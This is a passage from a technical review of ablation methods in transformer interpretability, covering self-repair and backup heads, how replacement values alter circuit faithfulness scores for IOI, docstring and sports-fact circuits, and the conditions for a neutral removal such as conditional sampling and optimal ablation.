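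The part of the apparent repair that comes from normalisation is best understood as a side effect of the edit, because rescaling produces it whether or not the network has learned to compensate. Rushing and Nanda warn that more of the repair may be a side effect of unfamiliar internal states.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss an explanation in which repair is ordinary computation. Many layers may be able to do the same job, and each does it only if earlier layers haven't. In the IOI task, the backup heads start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the main name-copying heads normally receive. They also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. On this account, ablating the main heads leaves the job undone, so later heads do it, as they would whenever earlier layers hadn't. The explanation doesn't cover every component. Rushing and Nanda's impression is that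 induction heads, for example, aren't repaired.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that correction is normal. The researchers compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in ordinary runs, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, so if the two outputs are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

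If a layer normally cancels part of the previous layer's output, ablating the earlier layer also removes the cancellation, which will look like repair. This can't be the whole explanation, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, where backup heads were discovered. The pattern was also strongest in the first two thirds of a model's layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda found repair mainly in later ones. Self-repair seems to be a mixture of normal correction, spare capacity and side effects of the ablation, in proportions that probably differ between components.

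### Finding backup heads

Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because removing a backup changes little while the main heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already ablated, and ranks heads by how much larger the effect on the model's output is in the second case.

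They tested this on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Zeroing the three main name-copying heads lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The table gives each ranking's AUROC for separating those eight heads from the other 133, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Replacement | Single ablation | Conditional ranking |
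|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The choice of replacement value changed the single-ablation score by 0.15 but the conditional score by only 0.033. Conditioning on the missing heads therefore mattered far more than the replacement value.

Normalisation doesn't explain the result. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their normal values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. The score under zero ablation rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so some of the remaining errors had evidently come from rescaling. The recovery also depended on which heads were removed. Ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average score of only 0.40.

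To test whether the backups compensate for the ablation, the researchers ablated the main heads again but held the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response affects the answer.

The high scores are less surprising given that Wang and colleagues identified the known backups by ablating the main heads, which gives a ranking based on the same intervention an advantage. This ranking also requires the experimenter to know which main heads to remove. The backups can also be detected in the intact model, where ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the main heads scored 0.93. That method was worse than the ablation-based ranking at choosing heads whose removal reproduced the effect of removing the known backups.

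### Comparing edits with natural variation

Some researchers now check whether their edits stay within the range of real activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) examines how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in its own answer. The edits suggest that the model stores its confidence at the line break right after the answer and retrieves it later. To rule out the possibility that the edits were just disrupting the model in general, the researchers compared edited activations with unedited ones from the same position, using cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths.

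All the cosine similarities were above 0.99, and the length ratios were between 0.91 and 1.10. For pairs of real activations from different questions, the middle 90% of cosine similarities ran from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios ran from 0.90 to 1.11. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their edits stayed well within natural variation. The length ratios support this, but a cosine similarity just above 0.99 would fall below the natural range.

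They also used the token after the line break as a control. At layer 25, corrupting the answer shifted the activations at both positions by about the same amount. Restoring the normal activation at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. This is good evidence against a general disturbance that depends only on the size of the edit. It doesn't show that the effect at the line break depends on the model's normal pathway, because later layers may be more sensitive to that position.

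A stronger control was to swap activations between questions. When one answer was high-confidence and the other low-confidence, the swap moved the stated confidence toward the donor's level, and this shift was larger than the disturbance from swaps between answers of equal confidence. Both kinds of swap insert a real activation from another question, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

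The similarity check is coarse. If activations from unrelated questions have a cosine similarity of 0.997 or more, most of their length must come from something they all share. Suppose one entry is always 1,000 and the rest of the vector, which holds everything specific to the question, has a length of 50. If an edit replaces that part with an equally long perpendicular vector that the model never produces, the cosine similarity is still 0.9975 and the length doesn't change. The edit passes both tests even though it removed everything specific to the question. Subtracting the average activation before comparing would make the check more sensitive.

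The check also examines one activation at a time, so it can't detect a contradiction with what other components carry.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking which neurons the edit activates. In their network, this would have exposed $n_3$ immediately. In a large model, most neurons are probably active on some real input, so an experimenter would have to look for unusual combinations of active neurons, but nearly every ablation produces those, even when the ablation is harmless.

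## Which conclusions about circuits changed with the ablation?

Researchers judge a circuit mainly by its faithfulness. They ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven published studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in their replacement values, how finely they divided the network, whether they ablated components or the connections between them, and which token positions they covered. Some started from the clean prompt and others from the corrupted one, and some ablated the circuit itself instead of the rest of the network. Any of these choices can change a score, so a difference between two scores is evidence about the replacement value only if everything else was the same.

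### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. With $M(x)$ for the intact model's logits and $F(x)$ for the logits after ablation, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)_{\text{right}} - F(x)_{\text{wrong}}]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)_{\text{right}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}]}$$

A score of 0% means that the ablated model gives the two names equal logits on average, and a negative score means that it gives the wrong name a higher logit on average. Since the intact model's average logit difference is 3.56, a score of 87% corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1 for the right name, compared with about 35 to 1 for the intact model.

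The original test kept the real outputs of the circuit's heads at the token positions the circuit specifies and replaced all other head outputs with means over three-name prompts. Miller and colleagues varied this test in several ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Use outputs from a single three-name prompt instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
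| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Ablate every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the prompts' percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues point out that such scores would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

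Only the first two rows concern the replacement value, and they may be the same effect. Let $\bar A_n$ be the average of a component's output over $n$ reference prompts. If those prompts come from the same distribution as the tested one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar A_n - A\|^2 = \left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\mathbb{E}\,\|A - \mu\|^2$$

When $n = 1$, this is resample ablation and the factor is 2. With seven prompts per template, about as many as Wang and colleagues used, the factor is 1.14. The formula doesn't apply exactly to three-name prompts, because their distribution differs from that of IOI prompts, but the random part of the error still shrinks as $n$ grows. So averaging over a few prompts may still push the model toward particular names, while averaging over many mostly removes information.

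That alone doesn't explain the lower average score. The names in the three-name prompts are independent of those in the tested prompt, so in a linear network their effects on the logit difference would cancel out over many prompts. The drop must come from nonlinear steps, possibly normalisation. A single activation vector is usually longer than an average of many, so resampling lengthens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then shrinks the circuit's contribution.

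### Connections, averages and token positions

The rise above 100% has a different cause. A head in the circuit sends its output to every later component, so ablating whole heads leaves some connections working that aren't part of the circuit. For instance, the published circuit has no direct connection from the heads that attend to the previous token to the heads that copy the name. The original test left that connection intact, so that test covered a larger circuit than the one Wang and colleagues described. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, each component received real outputs only from the heads that the circuit connects it to.

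Ablating more of the network raised the score. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, reports circuits that recovered up to 125% of the full model's preference for the right answer, and suggests that the ablation had removed pathways that weakened this preference. If the same is true of IOI, the circuit finds the right name but omits parts of the network that normally suppress it. The replacement values might also favour the right name directly. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

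The circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the intact model's can also depend on whether we average before or after dividing, a choice that has nothing to do with the network. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, while averaging the separate percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. On some real prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero. Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, seems safer because a few such prompts can't dominate the result.

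Averaging the scores hides how much they vary between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that recovers 60% on half of the prompts and 140% on the rest could average 100% without matching the model on any of them.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a circuit that completes Python docstrings by supplying the next argument's name. The model is a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. When the original study resampled the heads outside the circuit, the circuit ranked the right name first on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, and the circuit scored much higher with mean activations than with resampled ones.

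Keeping the docstring circuit only at its specified token positions lowered the score sharply, whichever unit the researchers ablated. They conclude that the circuit does significant computation at positions its description leaves out. The original test missed this property of the circuit because it ignored token positions.

### A network whose algorithm is known

Nobody independently knows the correct circuit in a trained network, so Miller and colleagues also used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights. One compiled model, X-Proportion, computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

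A single attention head does the counting. It has a connection directly from the input, which it uses only to get the position of each character. Each position has the same code in every prompt, so resampling the connection from another prompt leaves the codes unchanged and the model still works. Resampling therefore excludes the connection from the circuit, while zeroing includes it because the position codes are destroyed.

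Mean ablation could give either result. Averaging separately at each position preserves the codes, whereas pooling all positions gives every character the same code.

By Li and Janson's definitions, all the damage from zeroing here is spoofing, because the position codes contain no information about the particular prompt and replacing them with a fixed vector for each position would do no damage. The head does need the positions, though, so this isn't a false signal in the ordinary sense. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, so Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task.

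The distinction had already affected published results. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms on X-Proportion and another compiled model, which reverses a sequence. It scored the algorithms against the connections that the models need under zero ablation, but all three used resampling or an approximation of it. They were therefore penalized for leaving out connections whose role resampling can't detect.

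Miller and colleagues replaced the answer key with the connections needed under resampling, and changed two of the three algorithms to work on connections instead of whole components. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly. Researchers also test search algorithms against hand-found circuits, such as the one for IOI, and the same mismatch between ablation methods can make a good algorithm look bad in those tests.

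### A circuit that scored 0%

The third circuit in their study recalls facts about athletes. Given a prompt such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of", Pythia-2.8B has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. The original researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with mean activations. When Miller and colleagues instead used activations from a matched prompt about a player of another sport, accuracy fell to 0%.

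Mean-ablating the entire model gave roughly the 33% expected from guessing. Ablating it with activations from the matched prompt gave 0%, because those activations always indicated a wrong sport.

A useful circuit can score 0% accuracy. Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the logit of the right sport, and the rest of the network adds 2 to the logit of whichever sport its activations indicate. If the prompt is about a football player but the activations outside the circuit come from a baseball player, football gets 1 and baseball gets 2, so the network answers wrongly. If those activations are instead replaced with their means over all three sports, the rest of the network adds about 0.67 to each logit. Football then gets 1.67 and the others get 0.67, so the network answers correctly. The circuit contributes the same amount in both tests, but its accuracy is 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

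This ablation adds information even in Shannon's sense. The other player always has a different sport, so a replacement that indicates baseball rules out baseball as the answer. If the three sports are equally common and the other player's sport is equally likely to be either alternative, the replacement carries $\log_2 3 - 1 \approx 0.58$ bits about the right answer. Someone who knew how the experiment worked could use this to guess correctly half the time. But in training, activations for baseball went with baseball players, so the network answers baseball, the one sport that the replacement rules out.

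The original conclusion still holds. The researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, and didn't claim that their circuit could do the whole task alone. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed the model's performance with both kinds of replacement.

### Are circuits found by hand any good?

Li and Janson asked how close the hand-found circuits in GPT-2 small are to the best possible ones for two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The answer depended heavily on the ablation.

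To find better circuits, the search method gave each connection a coefficient between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (intact). Gradient descent adjusted the coefficients to keep the loss low with as few connections as possible. On IOI with counterfactual ablation, the method produced a circuit of 385 connections, 52% fewer than the smallest comparable circuit from an established search algorithm.

The table compares the ablation loss gap of the optimised circuits with that of the hand-found ones.

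| Ablation used for excluded connections | Size of optimised circuit | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Same as hand-found | 29% lower | 42% lower |
| Mean, resample or counterfactual | Smaller than hand-found | 84–85% lower | 70–84% lower |

Under optimal ablation, the hand-found IOI circuit's gap was about 41% above the best for its size, and the Greater-Than circuit's was about 72% above. Li and Janson call this approximately optimal, which seems generous for Greater-Than. But under the other ablation methods, the IOI circuit's gap was more than six times that of a smaller circuit.

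They argue that these circuits probably contain the important components, because people found them by carefully studying the mechanism. A measure on which the circuits score so poorly is therefore likely to include a lot of spoofing. A search algorithm can keep an irrelevant component just because ablating it would disturb relevant ones, whereas a person would leave it out.

The choice of metric can't explain why the hand-found circuits look so much better under optimal ablation. Wang and colleagues built their circuit to reproduce the difference between two logits, while Li and Janson scored the entire output distribution, but Li and Janson used that metric for every ablation method.

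A stronger objection is that optimal ablation trains its replacement constants. A constant can't identify the right name in a particular prompt, but it can supply something that every IOI prompt needs, such as a general push toward names. It might therefore make up for real omissions in the hand-found circuit, which would narrow the difference between any two circuits. The argument also depends on the hand-found circuits being nearly right, which is part of what a faithfulness test is supposed to establish.

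The comparison between methods is better supported. On IOI, the best circuit with 1,000 connections under optimal ablation had a loss gap 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Counterfactual ablation may leave some information about the prompt in place, so lost information can't explain why its gap is larger than optimal ablation's.

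### One head and one feature in Gemma

In 2026, a researcher posted an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, in which the choice of ablation reversed the result. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder to split the residual stream after layer 12 into about 16,000 features. One feature was active when a word or phrase appeared for a second time. The researcher ablated the attention heads in layer 12 one at a time to find out which one drove this feature, using 2,000 prompts containing a repeated pair of tokens.

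| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, head set to zero | Change in the feature, head set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

The researcher had half drafted an account of a circuit in which head 3 drives the feature, but dropped it after trying mean ablation. The post attributes the difference between the zero-ablation and mean-ablation results to zero being an output that heads don't normally produce.

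A simpler explanation involves no false signal. Suppose the feature's average activation is 10, and 5.7 of that comes from a fixed amount that head 3 adds on every prompt. Zeroing the head lowers the feature by 57%, and mean ablation doesn't change it. Both results would be correct, because the head supplies more than half of the activation but nothing that varies between prompts. This is plausible because the head writes directly into the stream from which the autoencoder computes the feature, with only one MLP block in between, so an unfamiliar value has little later computation to disrupt.

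The mean also came from the same prompts, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 responds to repetition the same way every time, some of that response remains in the mean. The code inserted one average vector at every position, which would dilute the response but not necessarily remove it. The small effect of mean ablation is therefore weak evidence that head 3 doesn't detect repetition.

The choice of method didn't affect the result for a second feature, which was active in parallel or repeated phrasing and fell by about 30% whether head 6 was set to zero or to its mean. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and the researcher didn't try resampling.

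### Results that held up

Li and Subramani also retested circuits of individual neurons with mean ablation, and their main conclusions held, as they did for the heads and MLP blocks described earlier. The table gives averages over five models and six tasks for circuits from two gradient-based search methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when they ablate the circuit than when they ablate a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points of accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

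| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Under both ablations, neuron circuits are specific to their task, but circuits of larger components mostly aren't. Switching the search method changed the necessity of the larger components about fivefold, while switching the ablation changed it by only 0.03. On average, the circuits that the two search methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components.

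These results may be robust partly because Li and Subramani ablated only the circuit. This replaces roughly a tenth of the model's components, whereas a faithfulness test replaces nearly all of them. Li and Subramani also kept the circuits fixed and changed only the final ablation, so their check doesn't show whether a search based on another ablation would select the same components.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, checked their results with eight replacement methods. They gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the symbols B and C and measured the difference between the logits of two possible answers. Neither answer was correct. What mattered was how far this difference changed when the number of B's rose from 50 to 150, which they call the count effect. They then looked for small sets of attention heads whose ablation removes the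 effect. With $\Delta$ for the count effect in the intact model and $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ for the effect after ablation, the share removed is

$$1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}$$

| Order of the symbols | Share removed by zeroing, main study | Lowest share across eight replacement methods |
|---|---|---|
| All B's first | 91% | 81% |
| All C's first | 66% | 52% |
| Alternating | 92% | 80% |
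| Random | 87% | 71% |

The check was a separate run at higher numerical precision, so the replacement method may not explain all of the difference between the columns. In the main study, random sets of heads from the same layers removed only 2% to 7% of the effect, so the selected heads clearly matter under all eight methods. But whether a set reaches Li and colleagues' 85% target depends on the method. Three of the four sets reached it in the main study, while none of the lowest shares did.

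The way they measured the effect probably helped. They compared two conditions, so the constant part of a head's contribution cancels, at least as long as later layers respond roughly linearly. Suppose a head adds 10 to the logit difference when there are few B's and 12 when there are many. Zeroing the head changes both contributions to 0, and setting it to its mean changes both to 11. Either way, the count effect falls by 2. The Gemma experiment measured the level of a feature in a single condition, so a constant could change the result.

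Li and colleagues also found that eight heads chosen using symbol sequences matter for a task in ordinary language. In this task, the model reads sixteen reports and decides which of two claims has more support. Zeroing the heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads. The comparison of eight methods covers only the symbol sequences, so the 8.2-point drop could still depend on the use of zeroing.

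Rankings of components also tend to change less between ablation methods than the sizes of their effects do. In Li and Janson's IOI test, mean ablation and resampling each had a rank correlation of about 0.83 with counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation had the highest correlation, at 0.91, and zero ablation had the lowest, at 0.59. Most methods would therefore give a similar rough list of the most important components, although such a list can still miss backup heads. Zero ablation is the most likely to give a different list.

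### Circuits that work under only one ablation

Some circuits in Senthil Kumar's work, by contrast, fail completely under a different ablation. The method trains a model so that a small circuit is enough for a task. Each round removes the least important connections, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. Activations from a matched corrupted prompt always replace the removed connections. Across four tasks and eight models, the final circuits were smaller than those a standard search found in the unmodified models in 30 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 8.1.

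Senthil Kumar also reports how three docstring circuits did when means replaced the removed connections.

| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 92% |

With counterfactual ablation, the final docstring circuits in these models of other sizes scored between 97% and 100%. Circuits in unmodified models were similarly sensitive to the type of ablation when they left out a comparable share of connections, so the sensitivity probably doesn't come only from the added weights learning to work with counterfactual replacements, though that may contribute. The circuits in unmodified models that worked under several ablations generally kept most of the network. Senthil Kumar suggests that sensitivity increases with the number of connections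 ablated. The three circuits in the table fit this pattern, but three cases are too few to establish it.

The scores of 0% are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four argument names. In the sports task, a score below chance came from replacements that always indicated a wrong answer, but a mean doesn't indicate a particular answer. A model that no longer tracks the arguments might always repeat the one it has just read, which would be wrong every time even if the ablation added no false signal. The comparison of circuit sizes is fair because both sides use counterfactual ablation, but the factor of 8.1 might not be the same under mean ablation.

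### Which disagreements come from false signals?

The sports circuit is the clearest case, because the replacements always indicated a wrong sport and the model's output followed them. False signals must also cause much of the difference between optimal ablation and the other methods in Li and Janson's circuit tests. They probably also contribute to the lower IOI scores under resampling, although the published scores don't separate them from effects such as normalisation.

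In other cases, the two tests measured different things. Zeroing X-Proportion's position codes tests whether the head depends on them, while resampling tests whether it depends on anything that varies between prompts. Ablating heads and ablating connections also test different IOI circuits, and only the one tested by ablating connections matches the published description. The changed conclusions in amnesic probing fit neither group, because INLP also removed information unrelated to the concept.

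Three disagreements remain unresolved. Hand-found circuits may score near the optimum because there is less spoofing or because the trained constants help them. To find out, researchers could give deliberately poor circuits optimal constants too and see whether they also come close to the best. Nobody has explained why two of the docstring circuits fail under mean ablation, but checking which wrong argument the models choose would be a start. The Gemma case would be the easiest to settle. The researcher could average head 3's output over prompts without a repetition and see whether the feature stays active.

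## What would a neutral removal require?

A neutral ablation would measure deletion alone, without any spoofing. For that, the replacement would have to meet four conditions:

1. It contains no information about the particular input.
2. It sends later layers no false signal, so they respond as though the information were missing.
3. It fits the rest of the network's state.
4. It leaves all other information intact.

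Each condition is easy to meet on its own. Replacing the activation with any constant meets the first, and leaving it unchanged meets the other three. Meeting all four at once is hard, partly because ordinary training gives a network no way to represent missing information. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), which traces individual predictions to small sets of components, points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output.

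### Why the conditions conflict

The first and third conditions conflict whenever the component's original output can be inferred from the rest of the network. Suppose two heads always write the same value, +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half. If we replace the first head's output, only the original value is consistent with the second head's output. A replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt will be inconsistent with it at least half the time.

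This is the normal situation in a transformer. A head computes its output from the residual stream, so the stream at the relevant positions determines that output exactly. Much of the relationship is linear. Oskin found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of the state it received.

The second condition conflicts with using a realistic value. In the idealised IOI model, each of the head's outputs marks some name, so a realistic replacement will often mark the wrong one. A vector that marks no name would avoid this, but the network never received one in training, so its response would be unpredictable.

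*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, although it studies steering rather than ablation. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, its average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in the order of the week. The researchers replaced the activation with points along a straight line between two days, which cuts across the loop. As they moved along the line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words near the middle of the line became more likely than any single answer.

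If the loop were a regular circle and the days equally common, mean ablation would insert the circle's centre. That point favours no day, but a model that had only lost the answer should give each day a probability of one seventh. The steering results suggest the real model might behave quite differently.

The fourth condition conflicts with the first when different kinds of information are correlated. Suppose profession and gender each have two equally common values, and one predicts the other 80% of the time. If an edit leaves profession fully readable, anyone can still guess gender with 80% accuracy, so at least 0.28 bits of information about gender must remain.

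### Sampling a value that fits

Conditional sampling prioritizes the third condition. It draws the replacement from the values the component takes when the rest of the state has its current value. Given the rest of the state $R$, the replacement $A'$ has the same distribution as the original value $A$ and is independent of it.

Li and Janson trace this idea to research on which input features matter for a model's output. For example, one method for images replaces a pixel with a value sampled conditional on the surrounding pixels.

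A simple case shows how much such a replacement removes. Let $A$ and $R$ be normally distributed numbers with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Then $A'$ has a correlation of $\rho^2$ with the original, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}(A'-A)^2 = 2(1-\rho^2), \qquad I(A';A) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^4)$$

| Correlation with the rest of the state | Mean squared change | Information kept about the original (bits) |
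|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 2.33 |

With a correlation of 0.99, the replacement is almost the same as the original, so the ablation changes very little. This can hide an important component. In the example with two identical heads, conditional sampling always returns the original value, so the first head would look irrelevant even if it were the only one that later layers used.

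The result also depends on what $R$ includes. If $R$ includes the whole residual stream before a head, the replacement is always the original. If $R$ includes nothing, the method becomes resample ablation. Counterfactual ablation is a compromise between the two, because it keeps most of the prompt fixed. Statistics can't determine which facts about the prompt to keep fixed, so the experimenter has to decide what to remove.

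### Staying near natural activations

A less strict version of the third condition requires only that the edited activation resemble natural ones. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative model often used for images, on a language model's activations. The paper uses it to keep steering edits realistic. In principle, such a model could also correct activations after an ablation.

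But such a correction may undo the ablation. In the earlier example, $y$ always equals $x - 5$. Centred projection changes the activation $(6, 1)$ to $(5, 1)$, which never occurs naturally. The nearest natural point is $(5.5, 0.5)$. Moving there restores half of what the projection removed from $x$ and also changes $y$, which the experimenter meant to leave alone.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, apply the same idea to concept erasure. Their method repeats these steps for each activation:

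1. Find the direction in which a change would most affect a nonlinear probe's prediction of the concept.
2. Find the nearest natural activations and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those natural directions, and give more weight to the ones with more variation.
4. Move the activation along the result, by no more than a fixed fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

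They retrain the probe every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. On text, they tested 39 combinations of 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety). After each erasure, they trained a new nonlinear probe for the concept and another for an attribute that the edit should preserve, such as profession.

The table gives leakage, which is how many percentage points the new probe scores above always guessing the most common label. The two columns use different limits on the loss of accuracy on the preserved attribute. Each average covers only the combinations in which the method stayed within the column's limit, and the number of combinations is in brackets.

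| Method | At most 1 point lost | At most 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |
| The same without the limit to natural directions | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |

MANCE++ applies LEACE and another projection before the steps above. The version in the last row leaks more and stays within the limits less often, so Avitan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the restriction to natural directions, which that version lacks. But that version also has no limit on how far each activation can move and uses one step size throughout, so some of the improvement may come from better-sized steps. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best round for each method from its test results, which favours methods with many rounds over LEACE.

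A bigger limitation for ablation is that they measured only what new probes could recover. They didn't put the edited activations back into the language models, so the results don't show whether later layers respond as though the concept were missing. Keeping edited activations close to natural ones can't ensure that response. If every natural activation indicates one gender or the other, a realistic edited activation probably will too, even when it no longer indicates the right one.

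Grant and colleagues try to make swaps between prompts more realistic. They add a term to the training of DAS directions that compares each patched activation $\hat h$ with $h_{CL}$, the average of natural activations that already have the intended values:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training directions on a version of this term alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 between patched and natural activations, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS training. Both methods were more than 99% accurate, but the directions trained on this term worked better on classes left out of training.

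They warn that smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways. The method is also hard to extend to removal, because it needs natural examples of the intended result. Prompts that repeat "Mary" are natural examples for a swap from "John" to "Mary". For a removal, the closest examples are three-name prompts, which aren't entirely neutral because they indicate that no name repeats.

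### Teaching the network a missing value

One could instead train the network to treat a particular value, such as zero, as missing, by sometimes setting a component to that value at random, whatever the input. When the later layers receive zero, they would do best to predict from everything else, which in the two-input classifier means giving even odds. Zero ablation would then send no false signal, and it would not conflict with the rest of the state, because the network would have often received zero alongside every combination of the other values.

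Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would measure deletion accurately in such a network, but they object that retraining changes the network, so the results may not apply to the original. They also object that the training favours spare components. If a single head carries the repeated name and training removes each head 10% of the time, the name is missing in 10% of runs. If a second head also carries it, the name is missing in only 1%. After such training, zeroing either head may do little harm, and it is harder to attribute the model's behaviour to particular components.

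These objections are strong when the aim is to explain an existing model. They matter less to someone designing a new one, who may accept some redundancy in return for a reliable way to remove components. The training also has to remove whole components, which standard dropout almost never does.

### The least harmful constant

Optimal ablation leaves the network unchanged and trains only the replacement. Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done on a task without the component. For a constant $a$, let

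$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L(M_A(X,a), M(X))$$

be the average loss against the intact model's predictions. Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that makes $g$ as small as possible.

They prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap. Any total ablation replaces the activation with some $A'$, constant or random, that is independent of the prompt. Learning that $A' = a$ therefore doesn't change which prompts are likely, and the average loss for that draw is just $g(a)$. With $\Delta$ for the loss gap,

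$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[g(A')] \ge g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

because an average can't be lower than the smallest value. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the prompt.

All total ablations remove the same information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ to spoofing. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on IOI, $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resampling and 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation, so spoofing accounted for at least 89%, 82% and 67% of the measured damage, respectively. The true shares could be higher, because gradient descent may not find the best constant, and even the best constant may cause some spoofing.

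For the median component, optimal ablation's gap was also 88.9% of counterfactual ablation's. But the average gap was 0.0035 for optimal ablation and 0.0296 for counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

Optimal ablation meets the first condition and comes as close to meeting the second as a constant can. The constant isn't chosen to be realistic, and it meets the third condition only when a contradiction would raise the loss. It fails the fourth if the component carries several kinds of information, because a constant removes them all.

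### Does the constant supply knowledge of the task?

A trained constant can contain facts about the set of prompts, such as that every IOI prompt should be followed by a name, and the base rate of each answer. Suppose a component decides between two labels, and the intact model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99. If the model prefers the first label on 90% of the prompts, the best constant makes the model give that label a probability of 0.892 on every prompt. The average KL divergence is then 0.29, compared with 0.64 if the model gives the two labels even odds. Including the base rate in the constant therefore reduces the component's measured importance by more than half.

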